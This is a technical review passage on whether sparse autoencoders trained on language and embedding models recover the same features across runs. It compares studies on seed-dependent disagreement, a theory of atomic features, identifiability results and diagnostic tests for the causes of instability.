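Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 directions each on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest coefficients for each input and sets the rest to zero. The two autoencoders were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so they differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights.

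Since the order of the directions is arbitrary, Paulo and Belrose paired them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total cosine similarity. They matched the encoder weights and decoder directions separately, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings and both cosines were at least 0.7. The two runs shared only 42% of their features. For autoencoders with 131,072 directions trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any of the other eight.

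Some unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. So an interpretable feature found in one run may be missing from another.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*. They also match directions with the Hungarian algorithm, but report the average absolute cosine between matched decoder directions. TopK autoencoders scored 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on the larger Gemma 2 2B, while autoencoders with the older penalty on Σ|zᵢ| scored 0.47 and 0.57. Random directions in Pythia's 768 dimensions would score about 0.15.

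These figures conflict less than they seem to, because one is an average cosine and the other is the share of features that match. If half the pairs had a cosine of 1 and the other half 0.6, the average would be 0.8, but only half would pass a threshold of 0.7. Song and colleagues also used half as many directions for Pythia, took the activations from a different place in the network, and reported the setting of each method that gave the highest agreement, which for Pythia was k = 20. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as either k or the number of directions rises, so a small k and a smaller dictionary both favour a high score.

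The two papers conflict over the older penalty. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments on GPT-2, it made runs agree more than TopK did. Rarely active features may explain part of the conflict. Song and colleagues found many of them in their penalised autoencoders, and such features lower the average agreement because different runs seldom learn them the same way. Even in their TopK autoencoders for Pythia, the average cosine similarity ranged from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most common.

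Agreement also depends on the amount of training data. Ghosh and colleagues compared autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. The share of features that met a strict matching criterion rose from 2% after 5 million tokens to 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference with these smaller amounts of data, so it doesn't indicate whether the features have stabilized.

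### Unstable directions in a shared subspace

More training data does not remove all of the disagreement. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature reappeared in the other runs, again requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for a match. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, while about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. As the training data increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

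The unstable features had little effect on the network's predictions. Setting some stable features to zero damaged them much more than setting four times as many unstable features to zero. The larger number was meant to compensate for unstable features being active less often.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the runs find the same subspace but choose different directions within it. Their evidence is that the subspace that best fitted one run's unstable directions also fitted those of other runs well. But the unstable directions had an effective dimension of about 60% of the layer's full dimension, and any two subspaces that large overlap a great deal.

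A simulation supports the mechanism more clearly. Gerasimov and colleagues placed 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 in general position and 20 in a single plane, and generated each data point by adding eight feature directions. The 80 features reappeared in nearly every run, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The dictionary theorems explain why. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most 3, but guaranteeing unique codes with eight active features requires a spark above 16. Runs can therefore disagree even when every feature is a straight direction.

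Their comparison of methods also shows that higher agreement does not necessarily mean a better description. With about the same number of active features, the older penalty left 0.3% of features unstable, compared with 9.8% for TopK. But it explained less of the variance in the activations, 83% compared with 89%.

### A theory of atomic features

A single underlying dictionary could still exist if each run recovers only part of it. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, develop this idea. They define an (m, k)-dictionary as a matrix B with m columns of length 1, together with a function u that gives every input x a non-negative code with at most k nonzero entries. For some fixed γ > 0, the matrix must also satisfy

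‖Bv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for every v with at most 2k nonzero entries. This is one half of the restricted isometry property, and it ensures that different codes give different vectors. Their postulate is that a network's representation f(x) has an exact description of this kind,

f(x) = Az(x) for every input x,

with M directions, at most K of them active at once. They call these M features *atomic*.

The classical theorems compare dictionaries of the same size and sparsity, whereas Peng and colleagues also consider rivals that differ in both. They assume that every combination of K features occurs, with strengths so varied that no finite collection of smaller subspaces contains them all. An (m, k)-dictionary that also describes f exactly must then be the atomic dictionary, up to order, if it meets any of these conditions:

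- m = M and k = K
- k < K
- m < M and k < 2K

The atomic dictionary meets only the condition m = M and k = K, so no exact description can meet either of the others. This means every exact description needs at least K active features on some inputs, or at least 2K if it has fewer than M directions.

The earlier example of three directions in a plane illustrates this trade-off. If only one feature is active at a time, K is 1. We can drop the diagonal direction and rebuild the vectors along it from the two axes, but each of those vectors then needs two coefficients instead of one.

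The proof starts with the K-dimensional subspace spanned by any K atomic directions. The rival's codes cover this subspace with finitely many subspaces of at most k dimensions each. A subspace cannot be a finite union of smaller ones, so one of the rival's subspaces must contain the K-dimensional subspace, and k is at least K. If k = K and m = M, the two sets of subspaces are the same, and intersecting these subspaces gives the individual directions, as in Hillar and Sommer's proof.

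The proof by contradiction assumes that m < M and k < 2K, and links each atomic direction to the rival directions that rebuild it. Any K atomic directions lie in one of the rival's subspaces, so together they link to fewer than 2K rival directions. Any set of up to 2K atomic directions is also linearly independent, so rebuilding them takes at least as many rival directions as there are atomic directions in the set. Peng and colleagues prove that these two facts are enough to pair each atomic direction with a different rival direction, by extending Hall's marriage theorem, a standard result on when such pairings exist. The rival must then have at least M directions, which contradicts m < M.

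The theorem does not exclude rivals that have more than M directions and at least K active features. Like Hillar and Sommer's theorem, it assumes that every combination of K features occurs, which is unrealistic for a large dictionary.

### What an autoencoder that is too small should find

Real autoencoders have a limited number of directions, rebuild activations inexactly and train on one particular collection of text. Peng and colleagues' second theorem, the *recovery principle*, deals with this case. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atomic feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all features except the m most common. The theorem assumes that exactly K features are active on every input, that each feature sometimes occurs without any given other one, and that the strengths of active features have a density between two positive bounds. Consider any (m, K)-dictionary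 whose average squared error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. It contains a close match for every atomic feature with

pᵢ ≥ C·T(m),

where C does not depend on m or M.

The argument starts from a dictionary that keeps the m most common atomic features and drops the rest. Its error is at most K·T(m), so a well-trained dictionary must have about this error or less. If it reconstructed a much more common feature badly, its error would be larger. When it reconstructs a combination of features well, one of its subspaces must nearly coincide with the true subspace. Intersecting such subspaces again gives single directions.

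Since T(m) shrinks as m grows, larger autoencoders should recover more of the most common features while keeping those that smaller ones found. However, if the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as 1/i², the theorem guarantees recovery of only on the order of √m features. Ignoring constants, that is about 100 for an autoencoder with 10,000 directions. Autoencoders recovered a much larger share in the paper's simulations. The theorem also requires setting k equal to K, which is unknown in practice.

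Some features occur only together with a more general one, as "jazz" does with "music". Their directions are not unique, as the earlier example of "not good" showed. Peng and colleagues prove that a sufficiently large autoencoder still recovers which inputs activate the general feature and each specific one.

### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn each text into one vector for search and comparison. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 directions on vectors from about 90 million texts, then matched decoder directions one to one between autoencoders, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the autoencoders with 4,096 directions, 72.6% of the directions for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match at all five larger sizes.

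They also trained autoencoders with 16,384 directions on five different collections of text. Any two of these autoencoders shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For principal components, the share was at most 15%, with a median of 1%.

Further runs on the Gemini vectors show how much of the disagreement comes from the seed and how much from other choices. The original autoencoders in the table had k = 32 at the two smaller sizes and k = 64 at the largest.

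| Directions | Matched with a new seed | Matched with k = 128 | Matched at every larger size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 76.0% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 50.3% | 48.5% |

When sparse autoencoders have 32,768 directions, changing only the seed leaves almost half of the directions unmatched, which is in line with Paulo and Belrose's results. At the two smaller sizes, changing k alters the directions more than changing the seed does.

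The persistent features also tended to be more common, as the recovery principle predicts. For autoencoders with 16,384 to 65,536 directions, a randomly chosen persistent feature was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80% to 92% of the time. But this is weak evidence for atomic features in particular, because any method should learn a pattern more reliably when it has more examples of it.

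The comparison with principal components is useful because their low scores make it unlikely that the collections are so similar that any method would find the same directions. But it is not a very demanding comparison, because principal components depend on correlations, which differ between collections, and components with similar variances can rotate freely. Cluster centres would be a harder comparison, because the same clusters of texts could recur across collections even if the vectors were not sparse sums of features.

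In a third test, Peng and colleagues looked for single features that identified known categories, such as a word's first letter, a city's country or a species' family. On average, the best features came from autoencoders with 65,536 or 131,072 directions. The feature for words beginning with "a" became less accurate at medium sizes and recovered at large ones, as their theory predicts. However, the dip disappeared when they let the smaller autoencoders use as many active features as the largest, so too strict a limit on the number of active features, k, probably caused it.

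These results support the theory's predictions for two embedding models. Peng and colleagues did not test the internal layers of models that generate text, where researchers more often use sparse autoencoders.

### When the dictionary agrees but the codes do not

A stable dictionary does not guarantee that separately trained autoencoders will agree on which features are active on a given input. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that, for some dictionaries, every continuous encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different features on some inputs. With the three directions in the plane, for example, different encoders could choose different codes for the same vector when two features are active.

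The restricted isometry property would prevent this, but it covers far too many combinations of features to check. Nelson and colleagues require it only for combinations that the data produce. For almost any two inputs, they take all the features active on either one and require the dictionary to nearly preserve the length of every code that uses only those features. They measure departures from this ideal with

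R(S) = tr(G²)/|S| − 1,

where S is a set of directions of length 1 and the matrix G contains their inner products. R(S) equals the sum of the squared cosines between different directions, divided by the number of directions, so it is zero when they are all perpendicular.

Suppose two autoencoders meet this condition, reconstruct almost every input with an error of at most ε, and have sufficiently varied codes. Nelson and colleagues prove that their dictionaries and codes then agree up to order and sign, within margins that shrink to zero as ε does. Real autoencoders are far from this limit. With inputs scaled to length 1, their mean squared errors on Pythia-160M were between 0.15 and 0.18.

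The researchers then changed the standard TopK autoencoder in three steps. They allowed negative coefficients, added a penalty on R(S), and replaced the encoder with one that refines its code five times. The table shows the average cosine between matched directions in different runs. It also shows the overlap between the runs' active features, which is the number active in both runs divided by the number active in either. The simulated data had 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions.

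| Autoencoder | Simulated: cosine | Simulated: overlap | Pythia: error | Pythia: cosine | Pythia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| With negative coefficients | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

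The simulated data had positive and negative coefficients, so allowing both signs unsurprisingly helped. After that change, the runs had nearly the same dictionary, but their active features overlapped by less than half. A slower search algorithm applied to the same dictionaries raised the overlap to 0.914, so the weak encoder caused most of the remaining disagreement. The five-step encoder removed nearly all of it.

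On Pythia, the five-step encoder gave the lowest error but also the lowest agreement. Nelson and colleagues conclude that training fails to find the best solution. Pythia's activations may also have no unique sparse linear description, in which case a more flexible encoder could reach a low error in more ways. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

The penalty reduced R(S) on Pythia from 0.183 to 0.114, close to the value of about 0.10 that the same number of random directions would give. The penalty made the codes from the search algorithm agree more, but those from the autoencoder's own encoder agree less. Overly similar directions are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the remaining disagreement.

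### Telling the causes of disagreement apart

Several of these causes could be at work in the same network, but they would leave different traces.

| Possible cause | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Too little data | Agreement keeps rising as the training data grow |
| Poor optimisation | Disagreeing runs have clearly different losses, or a run that starts from another run's solution ends with a lower loss |
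| Wrong k or dictionary size | Agreement is much higher at another setting, without a large loss of accuracy |
| Weak encoder | A better search algorithm finds matching codes with the dictionaries that training produced |
| Curved features | Runs agree on a subspace, and activations fill a curve or surface within it |
| Too many straight features in one subspace | Runs agree on a subspace, and inputs with one active feature lie on separate lines within it |

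Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local optima of the training loss, though they also mention that runs might convert curved features into straight directions in different ways. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many runs, kept those that reappeared most often, and used them as the starting point for new autoencoders. After brief training, the new autoencoders explained almost as much variance as ordinary ones. So dictionaries of similar quality can be more stable than the ones ordinary TopK training finds. But training also made some of the pooled features less stable again, which suggests that unstable directions can help reconstruction.

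Simulations by Song and colleagues show that agreement between runs can be low even when the true features are present. When the dictionary was twice as large as the true one, the average cosine similarity with the true directions was 0.95, but between runs it was only 0.77. Each true feature had several good approximations, and different runs matched different ones.

In another simulation by Song and colleagues, autoencoders recovered the true directions best when k equalled the true number of active features. The paper therefore recommends choosing k partly by how well runs agree. But this simulation had eight active features in only eight dimensions, where almost any eight directions can rebuild every vector, so it is a poor guide to sparse data. Agreement can also be high when k is too small, because every run may merge the same features.

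### Reproducible directions and the features a network uses

Principal component analysis returns the same directions every time on any fixed data set, provided that their variances differ, whether or not a network uses those directions. Sparse autoencoders are less certain to find the same features each time, so their agreement is more informative, but it is still mainly evidence about the training loss and the data. For example, if two features nearly always appear together at similar strength, the rotated dictionary described at the start has a lower sparsity penalty than the true one. Every run could then learn the same two blends of those features.

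Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether the training method alone produces agreement by training autoencoders on a GPT-2 model with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, so the stability they found in the trained model depends on what the network learned. Automatic explanations of features could still score well on the random model, so agreement between runs is a better check of whether features reflect what the network learned.

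To show that a network uses a particular direction, researchers have to change the activations and observe the output. The masking experiment on GPT-2 partly does this, but zeroing a feature removes all the information it carries, and a different set of directions in the same subspace could carry the same information. A more specific test would change the activations by equal amounts along a stable direction and along other directions in its subspace. If the network uses the stable direction, changes along it should more reliably affect the intended property without affecting others, including on inputs where several features are active.

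Existing intervention scores do not distinguish sharply between dictionaries. Ghosh and colleagues used a standard test that removes the features associated with one class of text and checks whether other classes are unaffected. Autoencoders trained on 5 million tokens scored close to the reference trained on 500 million, although for Gemma 2 2B only 2% of their features strictly matched. Many of the other features may have been moderately similar. Still, if dictionaries with so few close matches support interventions about equally well, experiments like the Golden Gate Bridge one cannot single out one dictionary.
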